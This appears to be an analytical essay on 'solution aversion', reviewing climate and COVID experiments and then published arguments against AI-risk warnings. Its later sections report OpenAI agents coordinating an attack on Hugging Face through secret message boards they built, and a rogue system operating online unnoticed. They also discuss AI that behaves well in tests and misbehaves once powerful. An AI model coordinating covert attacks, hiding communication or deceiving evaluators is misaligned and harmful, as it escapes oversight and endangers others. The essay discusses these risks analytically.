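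The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about climate opinion in 2019. Researchers had often treated people's rejection of evidence that clashed with their politics as a sign of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath pointed out that people who want only to be accurate will also reject such evidence if they differ in which sources they find credible or in what they already believed. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that researchers have recognized the difficulty since at least 1993. To tell whether someone has updated a belief correctly, one must know what they believed before and after, and also how strong they had reason to think the evidence was.

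Random assignment doesn't remove the problem of prior beliefs, because the views that gun-control supporters share may make one writer look competent and the other look foolish. Take Young and de‐Wit's rule for impartial speakers, where experts are always right and non-experts guess. Suppose a gun-control supporter thinks there is a 10% chance that looser gun laws would save lives, and a 50% chance that the writer is an expert. The writer then claims that looser laws would save lives. An expert would say this with probability 0.1 and a non-expert with probability 0.5, so the chance that the writer is an expert drops to

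(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If the same writer also warns that home intruders are a serious problem, the reader's belief in that problem rises from 50% to only 58%. Had the writer instead claimed that tighter laws would save lives, which this reader thinks 90% likely, the reader's estimate of the chance that the writer is an expert would have risen to 64%, and belief in the problem to 82%. Thinking a remedy is wrong-headed is therefore enough to leave readers less convinced of the problem than they would otherwise be, even if they suspect nobody of dishonesty and aren't trying to avoid an unpleasant conclusion.

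*Reasoning about climate change* similarly argues that when a claim conflicts with much of what someone knows, it can be more sensible to conclude that the source is unreliable than that everything else is wrong. Researchers therefore have to account for prior beliefs, and a link between politics and judgement that disappears when they do is not evidence of political motivation. Its disappearance isn't evidence against political motivation either, because political identity may have shaped the prior beliefs.

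Some evidence counts against a strong version of the bias account, in which clever people use their intelligence to defend what their side wants to hear. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final political beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would hold. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking tended to come closer to this standard. Everyone may still be biased, but this result would be surprising if people used their reasoning ability mainly to dismiss unwelcome information.

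Political scientists still disagree about how common the bias is. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) defends the view that support for a party leads people to embrace beliefs that flatter it. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research as a whole does not justify claims that such reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. Both can be right if the bias is real but occurs only in some cases.

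### Two replies on behalf of solution aversion

Defenders of the solution aversion explanation can point out that the effect varied with participants' belief in free markets in the air-pollution experiment and with their support for gun control in this one. A general distrust of scientists would not produce this pattern.

A more specific distrust would, however. Suppose a reader who is strongly committed to free markets thinks a speaker has a 0.3 chance of being honest if he proposes regulation and a 0.9 chance if he proposes a market remedy. A lukewarm supporter of free markets puts the chances at 0.8 and 0.9. By the formula above, switching from the regulatory remedy to the market remedy raises the committed reader's belief from 57% to 77%, but the lukewarm reader's only from 73% to 77%. The remedy matters more to people with stronger convictions about markets, as in the air-pollution experiment,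 even though neither reader has reasoned badly. The result on values is therefore much weaker evidence against source inference than against party loyalty.

Kahan, the Yale researcher who was sceptical about online samples, offers a related defence of motivated reasoning as a general explanation. Writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups people belong to. He argues that people weigh evidence by whether it suits their group, not by whether it fits what they already believed. The two should differ on new issues, where people have a group but not yet an opinion. This is a good answer to the claim that prior beliefs explain everything, but it is less effective against source inference, because people may distrust a speaker long before they form a view of the issue.

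The other reply is that Campbell and Kay kept the source of the scientific claim the same in both versions of each experiment, on climate and on air pollution. Readers who distrusted the IPCC or the American Lung Association should have distrusted it equally in both versions.

This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that Republicans happened to get their bad news from a less credible source, but the remedy may still have changed readers' opinion of the source. Someone who knows little about the IPCC may well decide that it is political after seeing its forecast next to a call for restrictive regulation. The intruder experiment is more vulnerable to this problem because each article argued for one side of the gun debate, so readers could easily guess the writer's politics. Campbell and Kay's experiments are evidence that remedies affect belief, but we can't tell from them how much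 of the effect comes from disliking the remedy.

### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct fix is to keep the remedy from revealing anything about the speaker. Participants could read a warning from an organization that recommends no policy, then learn that the researchers have picked a policy by coin toss and want to know what people think of it. Source inference predicts that the choice of policy will not affect belief in the warning, while solution aversion predicts that it will. Asking people how much they trust the speaker would be a poor substitute, because a person who wants to dismiss a warning can do so by deciding that the speaker is a liar. Low trust would then be a result of the bias, not an alternative explanation.

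An experiment by the economist Michael Thaler, which Little and Nunnari describe, controls for trust more cleverly. Thaler first asked people for their median guess about some quantity, the figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message, possibly false, that the truth was above or below this figure. By each person's own reckoning, a true message was equally likely to say "above" or "below", and so was a false one, so the direction of the message gave no clue to whether it was true. People still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted, which is hard to explain without motivated reasoning. The same method would work well for studying solution aversion. Researchers could ask people to guess the number of violent break-ins, present either a strict or a loose gun law as the solution, and see whether the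 law affected how far people trusted a message that the number was higher than their guess.

Little and Nunnari's own method relies on the order in which people learn the warning and the remedy. A rational person who learns both should reach the same belief whichever comes first. For example, someone who hears the warning from an apparently honest speaker may become 77% confident in it, then drop to 57% after discovering the speaker's agenda. Someone who knows about the agenda from the start goes straight to 57%. But if dislike of the remedy stops people from taking in the evidence, it will distort their beliefs more when they learn about the remedy first.

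They applied this to party endorsements with 1,500 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants judged six real state ballot propositions, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. For each proposition they saw, in random order, a reason for or against it and the names of two politicians on either side. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason. But it had no more influence when it came first, so participants do not seem to have used it as an excuse to ignore unwelcome reasons.

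An order effect can occur without any political motive, because people may fail to reconsider earlier evidence when doing so takes effort. The order test would also miss a motive that had already distorted people's starting beliefs. It cannot be applied to the 2014 climate result because, according to Duke's account, participants read the forecast before evaluating the policy, with no comparison group that saw them in the reverse order.

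Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that nobody had yet done this cleanly. To test solution aversion this way, researchers could give everyone the same warning and the same remedy, then hold a public lottery to decide who would lose part of their payment if the group adopted the remedy. The result of the lottery would be no evidence about the problem or whoever gave the warning, so if the losers then believed the warning less than the winners did, dislike of the cost would be by far the best explanation.

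Little and Nunnari's second study came close to this by randomly assigning people to argue for or against a ballot proposition. Participants who learned their side only after reading the evidence were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The assignment gave participants no information about the proposition's merits, so this is better evidence of motivated reasoning than anything in the endorsement study. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters because they spend so much of their time arguing.

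## Larger and later tests of the effect

Nobody appears to have published a standalone study that repeats the 2014 climate experiment with several thousand people, using the same two texts and the same question about temperatures. Researchers have instead run larger experiments that share some features with the original, and most found small effects or none.

### Emission limits and geoengineering

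The closest large experiment is one that Kahan began before solution aversion had a name. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. (The published version appeared in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*.)

Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, a scientific academy called for a limit on carbon dioxide even stricter than the United Nations target. In another, the same academy called for investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that remove carbon from the air. The academy said this would be more effective than even stricter emission limits. A control group read about a local board that wanted property developers to pay for traffic lights.

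Everyone then read the same scientific article, a composite of real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, so the planned limits would not prevent a series of environmental catastrophes. Participants rated how convincing the study was, whether its computer models were reliable and whether its scientists were biased.

Kahan and colleagues grouped people by values instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists" think highly of commerce and industry and dislike attacks on social elites, while "egalitarian communitarians" tend to see commerce and industry as sources of injustice. Hierarchical individualists who had read about geoengineering rated the study 0.17 standard deviations more valid than those who had read about emission limits. Among egalitarian communitarians, those who had read about geoengineering rated it 0.20 standard deviations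 less valid.

These shifts are small. If half of a group accepts a claim and people's leanings roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations raises acceptance by about 7 points, to 57%. Campbell and Kay found a 35-point shift among 40 Republicans. The standard error of the 0.17 estimate was 0.08, so the true shift could be anything from almost nothing to about 13 points.

When geoengineering replaced emission limits as the remedy, egalitarians thought less of the same evidence, by about as much as individualists thought more of it. The egalitarians' reaction is perhaps the more interesting of the two, because the 2014 climate experiment gave Democrats no remedy they would object to, and geoengineering is plausibly one.

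The control group also helps make up for the missing baseline in the 2014 design. The two camps were about as far apart after the geoengineering story as they were in the control group, so the technological remedy did not bring them closer together. Among Americans, the emission-limits story drove them further apart than the control story did. Aversion to emission limits among the individualists could explain this, but so could egalitarians viewing the study more favorably because they liked the remedy.

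The main limitation of this experiment is that the shift concerned the validity of a single article. Solution aversion is supposed to make people doubt the problem, and doubting one study is only a step towards that. Kahan and colleagues also measured how worried people were about climate change, and the gap between the camps on that measure did not differ significantly between the groups.

The stories also differed in more than their remedies. The emission-limits story had pictures of smokestacks and women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the geoengineering story had pictures of futuristic machines. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story did not match mainstream scientific opinion. Readers who noticed this had an ordinary reason to become more sceptical. However, the academy proposing the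 remedy had no connection with the people who wrote the article. This makes source inference a less natural explanation than in 2014, although some readers may regard all climate scientists as one group with one agenda.

*Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* reports a similar but narrower effect from a survey experiment on a representative British sample. Reading a short introduction to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, had no effect on most people's trust in climate science, but it raised trust among conservatives who had first been asked about paying taxes. This would be expected if the tax question brought an unwelcome remedy to mind and geoengineering then offered an alternative. But the effect appeared in one subgroup under one question order, and such results often fail to replicate. Merk and Wagner measured support for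 an environmental group, rather than belief, and found that geoengineering messages shown to about 340,000 Facebook users mostly neither raised nor lowered that support.

### Advice to change one's behaviour

People can also dislike a remedy because it would require something of them personally. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), in *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, showed climate messages to 1,915 people on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace whose conservative users Kahan had thought unrepresentative. Some messages recommended voluntary changes in behaviour and others recommended new laws. Palm and colleagues also varied whether the message came from a "climate scientist" or an unnamed source.

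Recommending changes in behaviour made people less willing to cut their own emissions or to support candidates who favour climate action. It also lowered their trust in climate scientists and their belief that climate change is speeding up. The source of the recommendation made no difference to these effects.

Solution aversion predicts the fall in belief, and because the remedy here was voluntary, readers can't simply have been objecting to government regulation. The fall in trust makes the result harder to interpret, because distrust could have caused the disbelief or been an excuse for it. The messages from an unnamed source don't distinguish between these explanations, since readers can suspect an anonymous writer of having an agenda too.

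Psychologists also call this sort of response reactance, meaning anger at a perceived threat to one's freedom. *When communication meets reactance*, a post on the University of Hamburg's Climate Matters blog, describes research by Bilfinger and colleagues (2026) in which appeals to change personal behaviour felt more threatening than messages about political measures. People in this state look for reasons the message is wrong and may question the messenger's credibility. If that happened in Palm's experiment, the tone of a recommendation could matter as much as the burden it imposes.

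Compulsion also seems to provoke people. Mother Jones (2026) reports on a survey of more than 3,000 Germans, which found that lifestyle mandates, such as bans on driving in city centres, could weaken people's existing environmental values, even among those who cared about climate change. This effect is related to solution aversion but not the same, because caring less about a problem is different from believing in it less.

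### A motive created with money

The previous experiments all changed what people read, but Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, changed people's motive instead. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected any data and would publish the result whatever it was. They randomly assigned 4,000 US adults, broadly representative of the population, to five groups of about 800.

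The main comparison was between two of these groups. People in one learned that $20 would go to a climate charity unless they chose to keep the money. People in the other could only decide how to divide $20 between two climate charities. Both groups then faced a surprise question, which asked them to guess how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. An accurate guess could earn up to $4, which gave people a financial reason to report what they actually believed.

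About 41% of the people who could take the money did so. The average guess of how many scientists were doubters was 33.3 in the group with this opportunity and 35.6 in the other group. If people adjust their beliefs to excuse selfish behaviour, the first group should have guessed higher. The difference of 2.2 points is small enough to be chance, with a 95% interval from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

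Two further tests also found nothing clear:

- **Choice of information.** Of those who could keep the $20, 49.7% chose to watch a video that played down climate change over one that followed the science. Among those who could not, 51.5% did. The interval for the difference runs from −6.7 to 3.2 points.
- **Behaviour.** People who knew about the choice of video before deciding about the money kept it 44% of the time, compared with 41% of those who did not know. The interval runs from −2.0 to 7.8 points.

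The questions seem able to detect real differences in outlook. In the group with no chance to keep the money, Republicans' guesses were 13 points higher than Democrats', and 60% of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats in the equivalent group. Having a selfish reason to doubt the science did not produce such a difference.

Averaging over everyone could hide an effect on the people who took the money. If only they had a reason to distort their beliefs, then

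average effect = 0.41 × effect on those who took the money.

Since the average effect is no more than 0.8 points, the effect on those who kept the money would be at most about 2 points. It could be larger if people who left the donation alone became more confident in the science, perhaps because they wanted to feel good about their sacrifice. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found hints of this in an unplanned analysis. Democrats given the chance to keep the money guessed about 4.5 points higher, and Republicans about 3.3 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

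The experiment behind this null result involved no policy, so accepting the science would not have meant a new tax or rule for participants. Their motive for doubting it was to excuse something they had just done. The $20 at stake was also worth only about $1 on average, because only one participant in ten received an extra payment and a random draw decided whether it depended on the donation or the guess. The experiment is good evidence that people do not readily bend their climate beliefs for a small personal gain, but much weaker evidence about people whose career or company would suffer from a remedy.

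*Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on property owners, who had more at stake. Some of them received full information about an environmental regulation's requirements, costs and timing. They learned the facts, but neither their support for the policy nor their climate preferences, measured with real incentives, changed significantly. If the cost of a remedy strongly affected how people saw the problem, spelling out the cost should have made some difference. Perhaps it didn't because owners already had a rough idea of what to expect.

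### A test on COVID-19

The best evidence from another field is an experiment reported in *Not My Pandemic* (2021), in which 438 Americans watched a video that emphasized either government regulation or market-driven solutions. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 after the video about regulation.

The researchers ran the experiment in September 2020. Both one-minute videos ended with expert forecasts that 280,000 Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own forecasts for each case. Conservatives and strong supporters of free markets forecast more deaths after the market video than after the government one, while liberals' forecasts did not differ significantly between the videos.

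This is the same pattern as in 2014, on a new subject and with about five times as many Republicans. It also holds up against the objection that a forecast of deaths depends on how well the remedy will work. On that basis, we might expect supporters of free markets who had just heard about the power of competition to forecast fewer deaths, but they forecast more.

But the support was inconsistent. Political ideology changed the effect of the video only on forecasts that assumed people would follow the guidelines, and belief in free markets changed it only on forecasts that assumed they would not. A robust effect should have appeared for both traits in both forecasts. The researchers also dropped 173 of the 611 people they had recruited, for not finishing or for failing attention checks, and they had no group that heard the forecasts without a remedy. The market video's one effect on liberals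 was to make them less supportive of emergency authorization for vaccines, but this was a change in their view of a remedy and is little evidence of whether they thought the virus dangerous.

### What ten famous messages achieved

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) began with five replication studies of three highly cited strategies for talking about climate change. These studies, with 3,216 participants in total, found limited evidence that the strategies persuade people. The megastudy then tested the ten most-cited strategies, again as a registered report, on 13,544 Americans, a far larger sample than Campbell and Kay's.

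Six of the ten messages significantly changed several preregistered attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about the scientific consensus did the most to increase belief that the world has warmed over the past century, but only by a few points.

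Campbell and Kay both co-authored the megastudy, but that does not establish that their market-friendly message was one of the ten, or one of the three in the replications. The results still matter for solution aversion because they show how much a short text can move Americans on climate change, and whether it moves one party much more than the other.

Voelkel and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied little between the parties, which they describe as inconsistent with theories on which targeted messages should work much better for some people than for others. To see why this matters, let R be a message's effect on Republicans, D its effect on everyone else, and s the Republican share of the sample. The average effect is then

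s × R + (1 − s) × D.

If 45% of the sample were Republican and a message raised belief by 35 points among Republicans but had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be about 16 points, four times the largest effect in the megastudy. An average effect of 4 points could still mean an effect of about 9 points among Republicans if nobody else responded. But the parties responded similarly, so the effects among Republicans must also have been small.

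A large effect would almost certainly have shown up in a sample this big. If the 13,544 participants were split evenly among ten messages and a control group, each group had about 1,230 people. With around 500 Republicans in each, a 35-point gap would be more than ten times its standard error.

Still, a persuasion experiment tests solution aversion only indirectly, because it compares a message that ought to help with no message, whereas solution aversion is a reaction to a remedy people dislike. Even if a text praising green technology raised belief by only 2 points, a text calling for a carbon tax could still lower it by 10. If the megastudy's control group was already thinking about regulation, the comparison would also miss any aversion this caused.

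Averages can also hide differences other than those between parties. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a separate test on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The effects were again fairly small, but they depended on how strongly people already believed in climate change. A message about scientific consensus raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada.

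Other attempts to tailor messages to conservatives have not clearly worked better. The plan for a further study, *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, cites a 2025 registered report by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, is more hopeful. In its digest of two research reviews, it suggests that free-market policies and conservative messengers may be among the best ways to persuade conservatives, but acknowledges that the reviews had too little data to compare audiences well.

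### The size of the effect

The most useful source for a sense of scale is *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pooled 396 results from 76 controlled experiments with 76,033 participants. The average intervention shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.10. If half of people accept a claim, that shift would raise acceptance to about 53%.

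Because interventions differ, Rode and colleagues also estimated that the true effect of a new one would probably fall between −0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations, or from about 2 percentage points in the wrong direction to 8 in the right one. The shift that Campbell and Kay found among Republicans, from 33% to 68%, is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is eleven times the average effect and almost five times the top of the range. Their experiment compared two remedies that might push in opposite directions, which could fairly double the expected gap, but 0.9 would still be far larger than one would expect from this literature.

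Political affiliation made no significant difference to the effects in the meta-analysis either, when all kinds of message were considered together. But the meta-analysis included too few experiments on economic messages for Rode and colleagues to separate those praising free-market solutions from those warning that warming would damage the economy. Affiliation could therefore still influence how people respond to messages about remedies.

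One finding more favourable to solution aversion is that interventions meant to make people sceptical, such as misinformation, had a significantly stronger average effect than those meant to convince them. If belief is easier to weaken than to strengthen, an unwelcome remedy could lower belief more than a welcome one raises it, and studies of persuasion would understate the problem. However, Rode and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which belief in climate change was only weakly linked to support for climate policy. If people had a strong tendency to judge climate change by its remedies, the link should have been stronger.

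We can combine the main numbers in a rough calculation. We start by assuming that switching from an unwelcome remedy to a welcome one has an effect similar to that of a typical climate message, with the average and spread that Rode and colleagues found. We then update this estimate with the two experiments that varied the remedy and reported results in a comparable form. Each number is weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error.

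| Evidence | Shift in standard deviations | Standard error or spread | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical climate message (Rode and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 63% |
| Hierarchical individualists (Kahan and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 36% |
| Republicans in the climate experiment (Campbell and Kay) | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1% |

The combined estimate is about 0.12 standard deviations, or a shift of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 9. Excluding the 2014 experiment, the most famous result in the field, lowers the estimate only to 0.11.

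Several inputs to this estimate are debatable. The effect may be smaller, because Kahan and colleagues measured opinions of a study and found a weaker result for belief in climate risk, and because journals' preference for positive results has probably inflated the published averages. The effect could be larger for issues on which people have not yet made up their minds, which might include AI, or for people with far more to lose than a survey respondent. None of these experiments tested people with that much at stake.

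On a familiar issue such as climate change, public acceptance of the problem is probably about 5 percentage points lower when it is presented with a remedy that offends people's values than with one that suits them. The effect could be close to zero, but one above 10 points would be surprising.

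## Published arguments that weigh AI warnings by their remedies

Published critics of AI warnings explain their reasoning, as the participants in the experiments did not, so readers can see what part the remedy plays in it. A writer who finds a proposed remedy intolerable can reject the policy, distrust the people proposing it, or doubt that the danger exists. Only the last of these is solution aversion. A text can at most show its author citing objections to the remedy as grounds for doubting the threat, because it can't show what the author would have believed if the remedy had been more acceptable.

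### Andreessen on extinction and other risks

In June 2023 the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* by its co-founder Marc Andreessen (2023). He considered five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He accepted only the last. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, Shin (2023) reports him saying that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. He therefore had policy in mind from the start, but this doesn't show that it shaped his view of the facts.

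His main argument against extinction risk is that the idea is a category error. Evolution primed animals to compete for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. In his view, it is not alive, so it has no goals and no reason to kill anyone. He also asks those who disagree for a testable hypothesis and what would falsify it. These arguments don't depend on policy, and would be just as good or bad if the people giving the warnings had asked only for incident reports.

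The inference from "not alive" to "no goals" is weak. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably steers towards checkmate. The demand for a test was fairer in 2023 than it is now. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes an investigation which found that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face using secret message boards they had built. This is far from extinction, but it shows lifeless software pursuing goals its makers did not want.

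Andreessen describes the people giving the warnings as demanding restrictions that range from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres and even nuclear war. He writes that their position is so unscientific and extreme that he will question their motives, which he would not normally do. He suggests that some AI builders confess to danger to make their work sound important, and he says professional risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". He also says the movement as a whole has become an apocalypse cult, and cites the proposed bans and airstrikes as part of the evidence.

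This is an open inference from the remedy to the speaker. Andreessen also considers the obvious alternative, that people propose extreme measures because they know something alarming, and rejects it on the grounds that they have worked themselves into a frenzy. But extreme proposals are poor evidence of frenzy. Suppose that people with good evidence of a coming catastrophe would call for a ban 60% of the time, and fanatics with no evidence 90% of the time. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after hearing a call for a ban, put the chance of good evidence at

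0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

That is a fall of only 10 points. Andreessen can't dismiss the speakers altogether without his separate arguments that the danger is unreal, and he says himself that attacking their motives isn't enough.

He moves most clearly from objecting to a remedy to dismissing the threat when he discusses the second fear, that AI will ruin society by spreading hate speech and misinformation. Nearly all of his reply concerns censorship. He argues that once a framework for restricting content exists, governments and activists will keep expanding it, and a small elite will end up deciding what AI may say. He never argues that AI-generated misinformation would be rare or harmless, yet he later includes "AI will not ruin our society" among the points he has established. His text closely resembles solution aversion, but it concerns harmful content, not loss of control.

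Andreessen treats misuse differently. He says there is "no question" that AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In reply to calls for a ban, he argues that enforcing one on maths and code would take totalitarian surveillance, but he doesn't doubt the threat. He proposes enforcing existing criminal laws and using AI for defence. He also accepts the danger that China will come to dominate AI, and he wants the West to respond by developing AI as fast as it can.

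Both dangers he accepts have remedies that let AI companies keep building. Solution aversion predicts this pattern, but someone who weighed the evidence first and looked for remedies afterwards could accept the same two dangers.

### Who gains from regulation

Andreessen uses an idea from economics about the prohibition of alcohol to explain who he thinks would profit from AI rules. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to save society from drink, while "bootleggers" made fortunes selling it illegally. He argues that the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) covered, he said that big companies want "a government-protected cartel". He cites as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the act left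 those banks bigger.

He also concedes that bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. So regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, is a reason to oppose a law but not evidence about whether the danger is real.

David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, has at different times attacked the evidence for AI warnings, the people who give them and the remedy they propose. In August 2025 he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because AI had not spiralled into uncontrollable superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). That is a claim about evidence, and later events can count against it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that two months later he accused the AI company Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", which is an argument about the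 speaker.

By August 2026 Sacks was arguing mainly about the remedy. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks warned that a regulator like the offices that license American drivers would make new models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China. He also wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." Sacks evidently thinks a great deal is at stake, though the danger he has in mind is too much power in a few hands rather than machines escaping control. The Hugging Face attack came between his earlier arguments and these, so it would be a mistake to attribute his change of emphasis to a change in remedies.

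Amodei's reply gives a way of checking the accusation of capture. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. If the rules work as he describes, Anthropic would bear costs that start-ups avoid, and listeners would have less reason to discount its warnings by source inference. The accusation would keep some force, since a company just above a threshold would probably find compliance harder than a giant would. (Kahn makes a similar concession about restaurant chains and food safety rules.)

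### Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about loss of control

The most developed case against drastic AI policy is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

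They describe the usual worry as a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they dispute the first step because they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

One reason is that organizations extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let a similar system make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that it won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

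A harder case is a system that behaves well during tests and misbehaves once it has enough power. They regard this as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. If detection fails, restricted access and automatic shut-offs should limit the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects how events might unfold, and further study would not remove the uncertainty.

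These arguments are about technology and organizations, so they don't get stronger when regulation gets more expensive. The events of 2026 have tested one of them, with mixed results. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during testing, before anyone had given them an important job, and Kahn reports that the company then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its test environments. This is roughly the shutdown and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But gradual trust protects outsiders only if early failures stay inside the test, and according to DT Next, the rogue system was active on the internet unnoticed for days before breaking into Hugging Face.

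### The harm that restrictions might do

Narayanan and Kapoor separately oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for building it, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Restrictions would also concentrate the market. If thousands of products depended on one model, a single flaw would expose all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. And only employees of a few companies could study the best models closely enough to make them safer.

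The earlier calculation about whether a remedy is worth its cost can include this argument. Suppose a restriction removes a share r of the expected loss, costs C, and creates new dangers with an expected harm of D. It is worth adopting if

r × p × L > C + D.

If a loss of 1,000 has a 1% probability and a restriction removes half the risk, the benefit is 5. The restriction is worth adopting if it has a cost of 2 and creates no new dangers. It isn't worth adopting if it also creates new dangers with an expected harm of 4, but those dangers don't change the 1% probability of the original loss. Similarly, a reader can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about nonproliferation and still think loss of control is just as likely.

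They themselves would refuse to estimate p, because they argue that estimates of AI risk are based on neither similar past events nor a precise model, and often differ by orders of magnitude. So they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever side turns out to be right.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could become uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, transparency, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
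| Open model releases and more competition | Helps | Could make control harder |
| Licensing and bans on open-weight models | Concentrates the market and creates weak points | Might help to contain it |

They recommend the first row without reservation and the second with caution and a readiness to change course, and reject the third. They call this general approach resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

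They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Under this principle, a more burdensome policy needs stronger evidence. The stricter standard applies to adopting the policy, not to believing in the danger, so it differs from solution aversion even though the two can look alike.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that sceptics of catastrophic AI risk came together as a camp in 2024, especially during the debate over California's AI safety bill. The proposed remedy evidently helped to organize the sceptics, but this does not show that it caused their doubts. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many opponents from outside the industry thought the government was overstepping its authority because they already found the justifications unconvincing. Their disbelief therefore came before their objection to the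 remedy. Nothing in the essay suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect AI companies either. They support safety regulation where market incentives fall short, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes the claim that gradual effects make AI comparable to earlier technologies, but accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct. The critic sees AI's unusual nature as a reason not to slow it down, arguing that the West can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

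On 21 May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan published an update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies may release. They agree that the misuse risks are real, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be in danger. They still oppose "extraordinary" interventions. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of three features it has: being precautionary, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release is less extraordinary, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare.

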